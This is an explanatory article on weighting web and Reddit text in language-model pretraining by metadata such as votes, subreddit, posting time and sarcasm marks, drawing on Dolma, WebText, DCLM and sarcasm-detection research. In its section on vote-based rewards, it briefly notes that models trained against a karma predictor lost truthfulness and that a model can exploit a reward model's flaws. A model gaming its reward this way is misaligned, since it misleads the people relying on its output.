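# Using source metadata to reduce the weight of joke and low-quality text in language model training

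## Web text, its metadata and the meaning of down-weighting

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. Much of the text comes from the web, which contains encyclopedia articles and repair manuals along with satire, spam and confident, sincere mistakes. Developers discard a great deal of web text before training, mostly based on the text itself. They can also use metadata, which is information about a text that the text does not contain, such as its address, date, author, votes or forum.

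Metadata partly records where a text came from and who handled it. If it distinguishes a joke from a manual, a developer can make the joke count for less in training. Down-weighting keeps a text in the training data but reduces its influence, usually by sampling it less often, whereas filtering removes it.

### From web page to training text

Training text usually comes from a crawl, a bulk copy of web pages that a program makes by following links. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives its crawls away, released one with 2.16 billion pages in October 2026. Commercial developers rarely explain how they turn a crawl into training text. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) documents the process for an open collection of three trillion tokens, with figures that show how much text is removed.

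They started from 25 crawls made between 2020 and 2023, totaling 175.1 terabytes. A language detector rejected pages that did not look English, which made up 61.7 percent of the data by size. Another pass deleted paragraphs that recur across many pages, mostly headers and navigation menus, leaving 27.7 terabytes. Dropping repeat copies of the same address then cut 53.2 percent of the documents, and removing empty documents and exact copies cut 14.9 percent of the rest. They next applied rules about form, including one against paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, and classifiers that cut hateful or obscene sentences. A final pass removed repeated paragraphs. None of these steps tests whether a page is a joke or whether it is accurate.

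The surviving text goes to the model as a stream of tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the token that actually followed more probable. For a document $d$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

$$L_d = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and the total is the sum of $L_d$ over all documents. The formula has no place for the author, the address or the votes. A thousand tokens of encyclopedia contribute a thousand terms and a thousand tokens of parody contribute a thousand more, with the same weight. If the parody appears at ten addresses and nobody removes the copies, it counts ten times.

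In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with two documents about Apple's Tim Cook, a meme saying that Tim doesn't cook anymore and a biography saying that he runs the company. They argue that human readers adjust for the source, while language models process everything "as equivalent samples". The formula does treat documents this way, but a model can still tell a meme from a biography by style and vocabulary, which are part of the text and can help it predict what comes next. Deadpan jokes are harder because their wording matches serious prose and only the page around them showed that they were jokes.

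### What the records contain

An ordinary web page comes with little metadata. Common Crawl distributes a plain-text version of each page with a short header giving the address, crawl date and length. The crawl date may be years after the page was written. A separate metadata file holds the page's title, descriptive tags and links. Common Crawl also uses those links to build a graph of which sites link to which. The graph gives some information even about sites that the crawler never reached. In a 2017 release, 65 million sites in the graph had pages in the crawls behind it, and another 320 million appeared only because other sites linked to them. However, the graph is a crude measure of how well regarded a site is, because it includes links to fonts and JavaScript libraries along with links that a writer chose.

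Forums keep much more metadata. Reddit, the forum that developers and researchers use most in this work, consists of user-run communities called subreddits, where members post, reply in threads and vote. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes an archive of about 652 million submissions (the posts that open threads) and 5.6 billion comments from June 2005 to April 2019. Each record gives the account name, the time of posting, the subreddit and the score, which is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. Reddit users call an account's running total karma. A comment also carries the identifiers of its thread and of the message it answers, so the conversation can be rebuilt. The metadata also includes flair, a short tag whose meaning depends on the subreddit, and markers for edited posts, locked threads and quarantined communities.

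A net score doesn't show how the votes split. Five upvotes and no downvotes give a score of 5, and so do 500 upvotes and 495 downvotes. The archive has a separate field for controversial comments, which recovers a little of this information. Some platforms provide both counts. For example, *iDRAMA-Scored-2024* (2024), a collection from the rival forum platform Scored, has separate fields for upvotes and downvotes.

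Archives preserve less information about moderation. Soldaini and colleagues took their Reddit text from the Pushshift archive and discarded posts that moderators had removed, so an archive can show that a post was removed, but the reason is harder to get. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) examined the source code that Reddit published until 2017. In that code, only a subreddit's own moderators receive the number of reports against a post, the reasons for them and the name of the moderator who removed it. When Reddit's staff or its automatic filters removed something, even the moderators received only the value "true", without a name.

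For about an hour in 2021, a fault on Reddit's side revealed some of the information behind that "true" by sending lyra, then a moderator of a few small subreddits, the internal reason for each spam removal. One sample line is for a comment from an account 0.06 days old, or about an hour and a half. It lists a spam score of 0.73 for the comment, a second "spammy" rating of 11 for the account, karma of −1 and four reports. It also lists the user's internet provider, email domain, browser, operating system, language settings and a fingerprint of the encrypted connection.

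No public archive contains most of these signals. They would help to catch spam but are less useful against jokes, because a ten-year-old account that has a confirmed history, uses a home internet connection and posts deadpan satire would score highly on all of them.

### What a Reddit licence buys

Fortune (2025) reported that Reddit has sold AI developers, including Google and OpenAI, access to its data since 2024. The exact fields they get remain unclear. In an announcement quoted in BetaNews's *Google can now train AI with Reddit posts*, Google said it would receive real-time, structured content and "enhanced signals" for understanding it, and listed training among the uses. The quoted passage does not name the signals.

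*Reddit 2025*, from the commercial data vendor Socialgist, describes a stream of all public posts and comments in near real time. The fields include the author's karma and profile text, author and link flair, parent and thread identifiers, the subreddit's size and the share of votes that were upvotes. This list gives an idea of what such a feed can hold, but it doesn't prove what Google or OpenAI receives.

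The comment count is always zero because the vendor captures a post before anyone has replied and does not update the figure. One sample post entered the index 46 seconds after publication and shows a score of 1. The sample comments have no score and their upvote field is empty, so anyone who wanted to weight comments by votes would have to collect the votes later. The old free archive has more complete vote data than the paid stream.

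Reddit is ending free access to new data. It set 13 November 2026 as the end date for its RSS feeds, a simple format for following new posts. According to staff announcements quoted by Heer in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (2026), unregistered programs will start to lose access to the public data interface on 12 January 2027 and lose the rest in March. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that current licensees will keep their access. Few new licensees may join them soon. The Straits Times reported in *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) that Reddit's shares fell 21 percent after the company announced no new data licences with its results for the second quarter of 2026.

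Outsiders will therefore depend more and more on old copies. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Reddit with the platform Moltbook, using Reddit posts from 2005 to 2009 that were obtained from the Pushshift archive through a file-sharing service. One sample record, a link to lightning pictures from March 2008, still includes its author, subreddit and score of 14. Those fields are still usable, but they cover a period before most of today's accounts existed.

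### What goes missing on the way

Copying can separate a text from its metadata. When someone pastes a forum joke into a blog, the copy lacks the joke's score, its flair and the name of the humour subreddit. Removing duplicates can then discard the original and keep the copy. Soldaini and colleagues found identical pages at several addresses, such as one news article in several online newspapers, and kept a single copy. Their method marks a text as a duplicate if the program has already processed the same text, so it keeps the address processed first, which may not be the original.

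Deduplication also removes evidence that a passage is a joke. Reddit users repeat certain passages word for word across threads for comic effect, a practice known as copypasta. After deduplication, only one copy remains, and it looks like ordinary text. A careful developer would record the number of copies and their URLs before deleting them.

Comments can also be separated from their threads. Soldaini and colleagues compared three ways of laying out Reddit conversations in an ablation, an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with one thing changed. Models did better when every submission and comment was its own document than when the documents were whole or partial threads. The researchers suspect that the artificial formatting of joined threads hurt performance. But a sarcastic answer without its question can read as sincere advice. In principle, a developer can avoid this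 loss by using the identifiers, which still exist, to look up the thread when choosing a weight, even if the model never reads it.

Votes go stale differently. The Pushshift records include the time of retrieval because scores change: a comment with a score of 3 on the day of the crawl may have reached 3,000 a week later, or −50. Reddit also adds noise to the scores it displays to confuse spam bots, which matters much more for a score of 2 than for one of 3,000. Coverage is uneven as well. *Reddit*, by NetLab UFRJ, tested the public interface and found that identical searches returned different numbers of posts depending on the sort order.

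Account history is the most informative record for spotting a habitual joker, but it is also the most easily lost. *Characterizing behavioral trends in a community driven discussion platform* (2019) uses the term "deleted author" for an account whose posts remain after its identity is gone. Nobody can connect those posts to one another or to anything else the person wrote on the site.

Privacy rules limit the use of other metadata. Reddit's May 2024 content policy bars buyers from archiving material that users have deleted and from constructing user identities for background checks, as Axios reported in *Reddit CEO* (2024). ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* reports that buyers also may not use posts to identify individuals or connect their personal information for any reason, and that Reddit does not sell users' personal information. Email domains and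 connection fingerprints are therefore unlikely to reach any licensee. A statistic such as "this account posts mainly in humour subreddits" looks easier to defend because it needs no real name, but licensees still have to delete it when the user deletes the posts it is based on.

Reddit runs a service that notifies licensees when posts are deleted so that they can remove the posts from their own systems. In June 2025, Reddit sued the AI developer Anthropic, alleging that it had collected posts without a licence and never connected to the service, as The Decoder reports in *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*. Anthropic disputes the claims, and a federal court has returned the case to a state court, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026).

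Forum metadata covers only a small part of a typical training set. Reddit supplied 89 billion of the 3,059 billion tokens in the Dolma collection, about 3 percent. Web crawls supplied 81 percent, and for those pages a developer has the address, the crawl date, the links and whatever the page's own tags contain.

### Four meanings of "low quality"

Developers usually describe the text they want to remove as low-quality, a phrase that covers at least four faults. A text can be badly written, insincere, unpopular or false. Soldaini and colleagues, who built filters for such text, note that "quality filter" does not properly describe the result, since the filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

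Their own data show that the usual measures of quality agree only loosely. One measure scored pages by how much they resemble Wikipedia. It works much like a quality classifier, a small model that predicts how closely a text resembles examples chosen as good. It rated 21.9 percent of the web text as high quality, 28.5 percent as medium and 49.6 percent as low. The researchers then applied their rules about punctuation, length and layout, expecting to remove mostly the low group, but the proportions did not change. The score and the rules were picking up different things, and both concern only the form of the text.

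Four made-up posts, each with just one of the faults, show how far apart the meanings can lie.

The advice "radiator cold at top = air in it, bleed it w the heating off" is badly written, but it is sincere, helpful and correct. If it appeared on a web page, the rule about final punctuation would delete it.

"Speaking as a pigeon, I can find my way home from hundreds of miles away" is insincere, since no pigeon wrote it. The sentence is tidy, readers would probably enjoy it, and what it implies about homing pigeons is true. Insincerity is easy to confuse with falsehood because most satire is both, but whether a sentence is sincere depends on what the writer intended, not on whether it is true.

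The comment "You can't see the Great Wall of China from the Moon" could easily be voted down to −40 in a thread full of people who believe you can, even though it is well written, sincere and correct.

Glass does not flow measurably at room temperature, and old window panes are uneven because of the way glassmakers used to produce them. Yet many people believe that "old windows are thicker at the bottom because glass is a liquid that flows very slowly", a clear sentence with a satisfying explanation. A false statement made by someone who believes it is an earnest error.

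The available metadata is much more useful for identifying some of these faults than others. A subreddit's name, a flair tag or a place in a thread can reveal that a post is a joke. The score records popularity, and using it to measure anything else requires further argument. Bad writing is visible in the text itself, so detecting it requires no metadata. No field, from the crawl header to the spam log, records whether a text is true. A false post, such as the one about window glass, could come from an old account in a serious science forum, with 2,000 upvotes and no reports.

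Removing the jokes does not help with that post, and it can make the error more prominent. Suppose a collection holds 100 posts about old windows, of which 50 are jokes, 30 are correct and 20 repeat the story about flowing glass. If a perfect joke detector deletes the 50 jokes, the error's share of the posts rises from 20 to 40 percent. This usefully reduces noise, but among the sincere posts, correct ones still outnumber mistaken ones by only three to two, as they did before.

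### Three ways to act on a signal

Once a developer has a signal, however imperfect, the training total can take it into account through a weight $w_d$ for each document:

$$L = \sum_d w_d \, L_d$$

Ordinary pretraining gives every document a weight of 1. Filtering gives a suspect document a weight of 0, which removes it from training. Down-weighting uses a value in between, and in practice a document with a weight of 0.2 usually appears in training a fifth as often as it otherwise would. Labelling leaves the weight at 1 and places a source label, a short string such as a web address, before the text, so that the model can learn to associate jokes with the kind of site that publishes them.

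## Turning votes into a quality score

On a forum, the obvious source for a document's weight is its score. Several developers have published their rules for turning votes into decisions about training text, and most of these rules fit in a sentence. It is harder to say what the rules measure, because people vote for many reasons and a score also depends on how many people saw the post.

### Cut-offs

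The best-known rule comes from WebText, the collection on which OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted cleaner text than a raw crawl offers, but filtering a whole crawl by hand would have cost far too much. They relied on Reddit users' votes instead, collecting the 45 million links to outside pages that had each received at least 3 karma and downloading the pages. After they removed duplicates, Wikipedia articles and various kinds of junk, slightly over 8 million documents remained, about 40 gigabytes of text.

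"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" describes WebText's threshold of 3 karma as a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", so the rule was never meant to keep jokes out. The threshold is also low. A Reddit post starts with a score of 1 because the site counts the author's own vote, so a link could enter WebText with only two upvotes from other users.

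Reddit users voted on the post, not directly on the page it linked to. If someone posts a link under the title "Worst plumbing advice I have ever seen" and 4,000 people upvote it because it's funny, the page with the bad advice easily passes the test. Some voters may not have opened the link. And an excellent repair manual that nobody ever posted to Reddit has no score, so it isn't in WebText.

For the Dolma collection, Soldaini and colleagues applied a similar cut-off to Reddit's own posts, dropping comments with a net score below 3. They also dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, submissions shorter than 400, anything longer than 40,000, and posts that their authors had marked as adult. They excluded everything from 26,123 subreddits, which they identified by merging existing lists of banned communities and adding every subreddit in which more than 10 percent of posts carried an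 adult tag. They filtered computer code in a similar way, removing projects with few or no stars, which are roughly GitHub's version of an upvote.

The reasons given for the vote rule have little to do with accuracy: low scores are more common among comments deep inside a thread and among posts likely to set off emotional arguments. Deep comments score low because few people scroll far enough to vote on them.

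The length rule probably filters out more jokes than the vote rule. Its minimum of 500 characters is around 85 words, and most one-liners are much shorter. A long piece of satire with a good score passes both rules. So does most of the longer material from joke subreddits, because the list of excluded communities has no category for humour.

Any cut-off discards most of the information in a score. A cut-off of 3, for example, treats scores of 3 and 3,000 alike, and scores of 2 and −50 alike. It also puts the boundary where scores are least reliable, since one stray vote, or the noise Reddit adds to displayed scores, can move a post from 2 to 3.

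### A graded score

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, offers two signals. Readers vote on answers, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Developers who wanted a model to rank answers combined the two into a single number. For an answer with $u$ upvotes,

$$s = \operatorname{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + a$$

where $a$ is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer whose votes come out negative gets −1.

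An accepted answer with 30 upvotes scores 6, because $\log_2 31$ is 4.95, which rounds to 5, and acceptance adds 1. An answer with 3 upvotes that the asker did not accept scores $\log_2 4 = 2$, and one with 300 upvotes and no acceptance scores 8. Without acceptance, going from 3 upvotes to 30 adds 3 points, and so does going from 30 to 300. This seems sensible, because the second increase mostly reflects a larger audience.

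Rounding removes small differences in votes, so every answer with between 22 and 44 upvotes gets 5 points before acceptance. Acceptance adds as much as doubling the votes, so an accepted answer with 30 upvotes ties with an unaccepted one that has 60. The formula is more sensitive to single votes at the bottom of the scale, where zero, one and two upvotes give 0, 1 and 2 points.

The acceptance mark is mixed evidence of an answer's quality. It comes from the asker, the one person in the thread known not to have had the answer, but the asker may have tried the suggestion, which few voters will have done.

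The developers used these scores only to form pairs. They picked two answers to the same question with different scores, labelled the higher-scoring one as better, and skipped questions without such a pair. This gave them 5.8 million pairs for training. A developer could instead use $s$ as a sampling weight in pretraining. The accepted answer with 30 votes would then appear three times as often as the one with 3 votes, whereas weighting by raw votes would make it appear ten times as often.

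### Votes at second hand

Most web pages have no votes, but developers can extend voters' judgement to them by training a quality classifier. They train it to distinguish text that did well on a forum from random web pages, then use it to rate pages without votes. OpenAI did this in 2020 for GPT-3. Its examples of good text included Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Pages that resembled these examples were more likely to stay in the training data.

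DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a benchmark for comparing ways to select training data, and its own classifier uses votes more directly. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the two sources of the classifier's good examples. One is OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and responses for training assistants. The other is r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. From each ELI5 thread with at least three comments, the developers took the question and the highest-scoring answer, if that answer had at least 5 points. When answers tied, they chose the longest. They used 200,000 good examples, half from OpenHermes, and 200,000 random web pages. They then kept the 10 percent of their web pool that the classifier rated highest. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and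 Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports a trial of the same two sources in another pipeline.

The bad examples are random web pages, chosen without specifically selecting low-scoring ELI5 answers, so the classifier gets no direct comparison between explanations that voters liked and ones they disliked. Instead, it can learn how ELI5 explanations and assistant responses differ from the rest of the web, and the most obvious difference is their format.

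The design of the classifier makes this worse. DCLM uses fastText, which in effect learns one number $r_w$ for each word $w$ and averages those numbers over the $n$ words of a page:

$$P(\text{good}) = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{w_i}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. DCLM's version also has numbers for pairs of neighbouring words, but word order otherwise has no effect. Such a classifier is fast enough to run on trillions of tokens, but it can't follow an argument or detect irony.

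Because the design is simple, researchers can find out which words matter most. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists them for DCLM. Words that raise a page's rating include "Why", "Answer:", "Question:", "assistant." and "ELI5". Words that lower it include "Comment", "Posted", "Post" and "Re:", which are common on ordinary forum pages. The classifier therefore gives lower ratings to pages that look like forum pages, even though half of its good examples come from a forum.

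News articles may also score too low. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a classifier on DCLM's recipe. The texts it gave a 0 percent chance of being good included many well-formed ones, particularly texts that resembled news articles. The sample they print is a readable list of companies' donations during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also found gibberish that the classifier rated at 100 percent.

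Seo and colleagues suggest that because news is common in web crawls and rare among the question-and-answer examples, the classifier learned to treat news style as a sign of low quality. For the gibberish, they suspect that OpenHermes contains enough code and mathematics that the classifier learned to score any jumble of symbols highly. They show only a handful of cases and don't count how often such mistakes happen, but the word list fits the first hypothesis well. Models trained on DCLM's selection still do well on benchmarks, though many of these also consist of questions and answers.

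### Visibility and herding

Even on its home forum a score mixes two things. Suppose $n$ people see a comment, a share $p$ of them upvote it and a share $q$ downvote it. The expected score is then

$$n\,(p-q)$$

The difference $p-q$ reflects what readers thought of the comment, while $n$ depends largely on circumstances. A comment with a 2 percent margin in its favour that 10,000 people see gets around 200 points. A comment with a 6 percent margin that only 500 people see gets 30.

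Time of posting affects $n$, because a comment posted in the first few minutes of a thread can gain readers for as long as the thread is active, while one posted the next day may arrive after nearly everybody has left. Forums also commonly show high-scoring comments first, so an early lead brings more readers, who can then extend it. Scores depend on forum size too, since three points are hard to get in a community with 40 active members and nearly automatic in one with millions. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, add the author's reputation and the platform's recommendation algorithm to the things that distort raw vote counts.

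An experiment by Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, gives some idea of how much the circumstances of posting affect a comment's success. They trained a small language model to predict whether a Reddit comment would do well, using about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. Given only the text of the conversation, the model ranked a random successful comment above a random unsuccessful one 75.0 percent of the time. Adding facts that aren't in the comment, namely the subreddit's name and the date and time of posting, raised this to 77.2 percent. The gain is small, and part of it may come from the model learning what each community likes.

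Votes also change later votes. The clearest evidence is a randomised experiment that Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published in 2013. It covered 101,281 comments posted over five months on a news-sharing site where users rate each other's comments. As comments appeared, the researchers randomly gave 4,049 an artificial upvote and 1,942 an artificial downvote, and left the rest alone. Because the choice was random, the three groups were of equal quality on average, and any later difference had to come from that one vote.

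The first person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it. These comments ended with scores 25 percent higher on average than the untouched ones. The artificial downvote attracted some further downvotes, but other users responded by voting the comments back up, and their final scores were about normal.

The site did not sort comments by score, so the 25 percent excludes any benefit from a better position on the page. On a forum that does sort them, an early upvote presumably helps both by influencing later voters and by moving the comment up the page, so early upvotes would also be the most useful ones to buy. Because of the asymmetry, luck mostly raises scores. A mediocre comment that receives one friendly vote in its first minute has a good chance of passing a data filter with a threshold of 3, and this effect can't be detected from the final score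 alone.

### Correcting for visibility

One remedy is to compare only answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues did this with 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and sorted them into four levels, from 0 to 3, leaving out questions with fewer than four usable answers. Ranking within a question removes the effects of forum size and the question's popularity, because all the answers share both. It doesn't remove the advantage of having answered first, and the researchers acknowledge that such effects remain. It also discards information about the quality of the whole thread, so the top-voted answer reaches level 3 even in a thread full of nonsense.

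The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a collection of 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments, accounts for timing by including a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one was not written first. A later comment had less time to collect votes, so if it still scored higher, readers probably did prefer it. An earlier comment may be ahead only because of its head start, so those pairs are left out, which discards a lot of data. The rule also produces comparisons, while a training pipeline needs a weight for each document. A developer would have to convert the comparisons into weights, for example by counting how many of its usable comparisons a comment wins.

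Scott and Roberts label a comment as successful if its score is at least 40 percent of the score of its parent, the message it answers. A reply to a comment with 10 points needs 4, and a reply to one with 3,000 needs 1,200. This adjusts for the size of the forum and, to some degree, for depth, since a reply and its parent are in the same part of the thread. The rule gives odd results when the parent's score is low. A reply to a comment with 1 or 2 points succeeds with the single point it starts with, before anyone else has voted. Taken literally, the rule also counts a reply at −3 as a success if its parent is at −10.

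A made-up thread shows how the methods differ. Someone asks why old window panes are thicker at the bottom, and the post gets 1,000 points. Four comments follow. For the last column, the post counts as the parent.

| Comment | Posted | Score | Passes a cut-off of 3 | Log score | Level within thread | Reaches 40% of parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Glass is a very slow liquid" | 9:05 | 900 | yes | 10 | 2 | yes |
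| A joke about the landlord | 9:20 | 1,400 | yes | 10 | 3 | yes |
| "Following, I want to know too" | 9:40 | 2 | no | 2 | 0 | no |
| How glassmakers used to make panes | 13:00 | 60 | yes | 6 | 1 | no |

The simple cut-off removes only the comment with no content. The logarithm gives the joke and the slow-liquid story equal scores, well above the correct explanation. Ranking within the thread puts the joke first. Scaling by the parent marks the correct explanation as a failure because it was posted four hours late.

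The timestamp rule allows only two comparisons. The joke beats the slow-liquid story, and the explanation beats the comment with no content. The rule doesn't rank the explanation against the two popular comments, because both had more time to collect votes. This is the right way to treat a late answer. The logarithm, the ranking within the thread and the parent rule all place the explanation below both popular comments, and the simple cut-off avoids this only because it treats all three alike. The timestamp rule still ranks the joke above the slow-liquid story, which is a sincere answer, because readers in this thread liked the joke more. Correcting for visibility only improves the estimate of what readers liked.

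### What voters reward

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out what that is by having a language model rate each answer on logic (claims, evidence and reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to shared values) and expression (readability, striking comparisons and memorable phrases). They then checked how each rating varied with an answer's level within its question, using 900 questions with one answer at each level.

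On questions classed as objective, expression had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the vote level, affect 0.08 and logic −0.10. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The figures for subjective questions were almost the same, at 0.22, 0.06 and −0.08, and all of these correlations are weak. A simple predictor that used the detailed ratings from all three dimensions picked the answer with the most votes 43.5 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing, so votes depend mostly on other things. Explicit reasoning did not help even on objective questions, where one might expect readers to want it most.

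The study doesn't measure humour separately. A good joke would probably fall under expression, which includes irony and compressed, quotable phrasing, but the researchers warn that their rating model may misread sarcasm.

The same study suggests that language models are bad at guessing votes, so developers who lose access to real votes may not be able to replace them this way. Four language models acting as judges identified the most popular of four answers in only 8 to 16 percent of cases, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. When the researchers asked models to write answers that would be popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification, which real voters had not rewarded.

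Scott and Roberts used their predictor of Reddit success as a reward for training language models. A model writes a reply, the predictor estimates how likely the reply is to do well, and training makes highly rated replies more probable. How the model changes is a clue to what earns karma. They trained six models, ranging from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations.

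Scores on a humour test rose in all six models under both conditions, which fits the idea that voters reward humour. But the largest gain was only from 0.498 to 0.527, and the score of one model rose from 0.500 to just 0.501. Jokes make up half of the underlying dataset, so if these figures are accuracies, the models performed close to chance both before and after.

The effect on truthfulness was larger but less uniform. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, all six models got worse after training on ordinary chat. Falcon-7B, for instance, went from −21.6 to −35.1 on a scale where higher is better. After training on Reddit conversations, three models got worse and three improved, so the abstract's statement that factuality fell across all conditions is too strong. The result with ordinary chat is more informative because that training included no Reddit text, and the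 reward was its only link to the site. The ordinary-chat models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, fell by at most 0.01, so the training probably hadn't simply damaged them. This is still indirect evidence about voters, because the reward came from a small model that imitated voting, and a language model can learn to exploit the flaws in such a model with text that no Reddit user would upvote.

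Scott and Roberts also found that a predictor given the subreddit and time of posting was more accurate than one given only the text, but made a worse reward. Falcon-1B's humour score ended slightly below where it had started, at 0.491, and its toxicity rose from 0.058 to 0.100, whereas the text-only reward had lowered it to 0.041. Scott and Roberts think the extra fields let the predictor forecast success from the place and hour and rely less on the reply. They tested this on only two small models, and the other one became less toxic. Still, a developer building a quality score is tempted to favour predictive accuracy, because it is much easier to check how well a model predicts karma than whether karma was worth predicting.

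The meaning of a score also depends on the forum. A score of 2,000 points may indicate useful advice in a home repair forum, but most likely indicates a better joke in a joke forum. If a developer increases every document's weight in line with its score, the best jokes will get the most weight unless another signal has already identified them as jokes.

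## Recognising jokes from account history and posting context

Votes don't distinguish a popular joke from a popular answer, so a developer who wants to weight them differently needs another way to recognise the joke. The words alone are often not enough. *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (Kolchinski and Potts, 2018) gives the example "Great idea!", which is praise or scorn depending on who says it and about what. *Modelling Context with User Embeddings* (2016) discusses a political tweet that readers can't confidently classify unless they know the author's leanings.

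Kolchinski and Potts cite a study in which even human graders needed more context, such as the author's history or the subreddit's norms, for roughly 30 percent of the 3,000 or so Reddit comments they labelled. The comments that confused people were largely the same ones that a simple word-based classifier got wrong.

The evidence for whether a comment is a joke can lie outside the sentence itself. For example, an invented comment might read "Paint over the smoke alarm, it stops the beeping." In a joke subreddit, it is probably a joke. If its parent comment asks for the worst advice a landlord ever gave, it is an anecdote. Other evidence might include a reply such as "my landlord does this too", a "/s" at the end of the comment, which Reddit users add to mark sarcasm, or fifty similarly bad household tips in the author's earlier posts.

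According to *FakeSpotter* (2026), satirical articles and misinformation share emotional language, villains and unverifiable claims, so a classifier given only the text can't reliably tell them apart.

The best small classifier in *WISE* (Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury, 2025) separated satire from fake news with 87.6 percent accuracy on 20,000 Reddit titles, half of each kind. But the underlying collection assigns labels by subreddit, so the classifier may have partly learned the typical style of satire forums. A training filter must also separate satire from all other web text, most of which isn't fake news.

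### What the author and audience add

Bamman and Smith measured how much context helps in detecting sarcasm in *Contextualized Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2015). They collected 9,767 replies that ended in #sarcasm or #sarcastic and an equal number of tweets from users who had not used those tags. They deleted the tags, trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tested it only on authors who were not in the training data.

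| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 75.4% |
| The tweet and the message it answers | 77.3% |
| The tweet and facts about the addressee | 79.0% |
| The tweet and facts about the author | 84.9% |
| All of these | 85.1% |

Almost all of the gain came from information about the author. A classifier given only the characteristic words of the author's other tweets, and not the tweet being classified, reached 81.2 percent accuracy. Lyu (2016) reproduced Bamman and Smith's results in *Sarcasm Detection on Twitter*.

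These figures are hard to interpret because the sarcastic tweets came from people who use the #sarcasm tag, and the others came from people who apparently don't. A classifier could do well by recognising the kind of person who uses the tag, even if it couldn't tell that person's jokes from their serious posts. Some of the useful features, including being male and living in a US time zone, suggest this may have happened. A developer needs to separate jokes from serious posts by the same person, because even people who joke often sometimes ask real questions.

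Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, tested whether models could detect a sarcastic tweet from its author's earlier tweets alone. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are sarcastic with the share of sarcastic tweets that are flagged. On 27,177 tweets labelled by hashtag, a model that read only the author's earlier tweets scored 0.922, while one that read only the tweet itself scored 0.863. On 701 tweets labelled by outside annotators, the best model using only earlier tweets scored 0.546, compared with 0.711 using only the tweet itself.

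They then relabelled the 701 tweets by hashtag, and the best history-only score rose to 0.827. They conclude that an author's history predicts whether the author intends sarcasm but not whether other people perceive it. However, part of the rise comes from the larger share of tweets labelled sarcastic, which was 58 percent with hashtags and 27 percent with annotators. If F1 refers to the sarcastic class, as it usually does, calling every tweet sarcastic would score 0.73 with the hashtag labels and 0.43 with the annotators' labels. The test set also held only 62 tweets.

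### The "/s" mark and the author's record

Some Reddit users mark sarcastic comments with "/s". Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used this mark to build SARC, a collection of 533 million comments from 2009 to 2017, of which about 1.3 million carry it. They included only people who had already written "/s", so that a missing mark would be some evidence of sincerity, and counted it only at the end of a comment. They also left out the replies below a sarcastic comment, because people often carry on the joke without marking it.

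To check the labels, the researchers read 500 comments marked "/s" and 500 unmarked comments in context. Only 1 percent of the marked comments were not sarcastic. Of the unmarked comments, 2 percent were sarcastic, which is eight times the 0.25 percent of all comments that carry the mark. This implies more than 10 million unmarked sarcastic comments in the whole collection, so "/s" finds only about 11 percent of the sarcasm. The estimate is rough because it is based on just ten sarcastic comments in the unmarked sample.

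A developer can treat "/s" as reliable evidence of a joke but can conclude almost nothing from its absence. People mostly add it when they fear being taken seriously, so jokes they think are obvious usually go unmarked. A joke that is obvious to the readers they have in mind may not be obvious to a language model.

Khodak and colleagues also gave five people 100 pairs of replies to the same comment and asked which reply in each pair was sarcastic. The participants could see the thread. Individuals were right 81.6 percent of the time on average, and the majority vote was right 92 percent of the time. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the replies was right 75.8 percent of the time on the same kind of task. The researchers found that comment scores did little to identify sarcasm, because sarcastic and sincere comments had similar score distributions.

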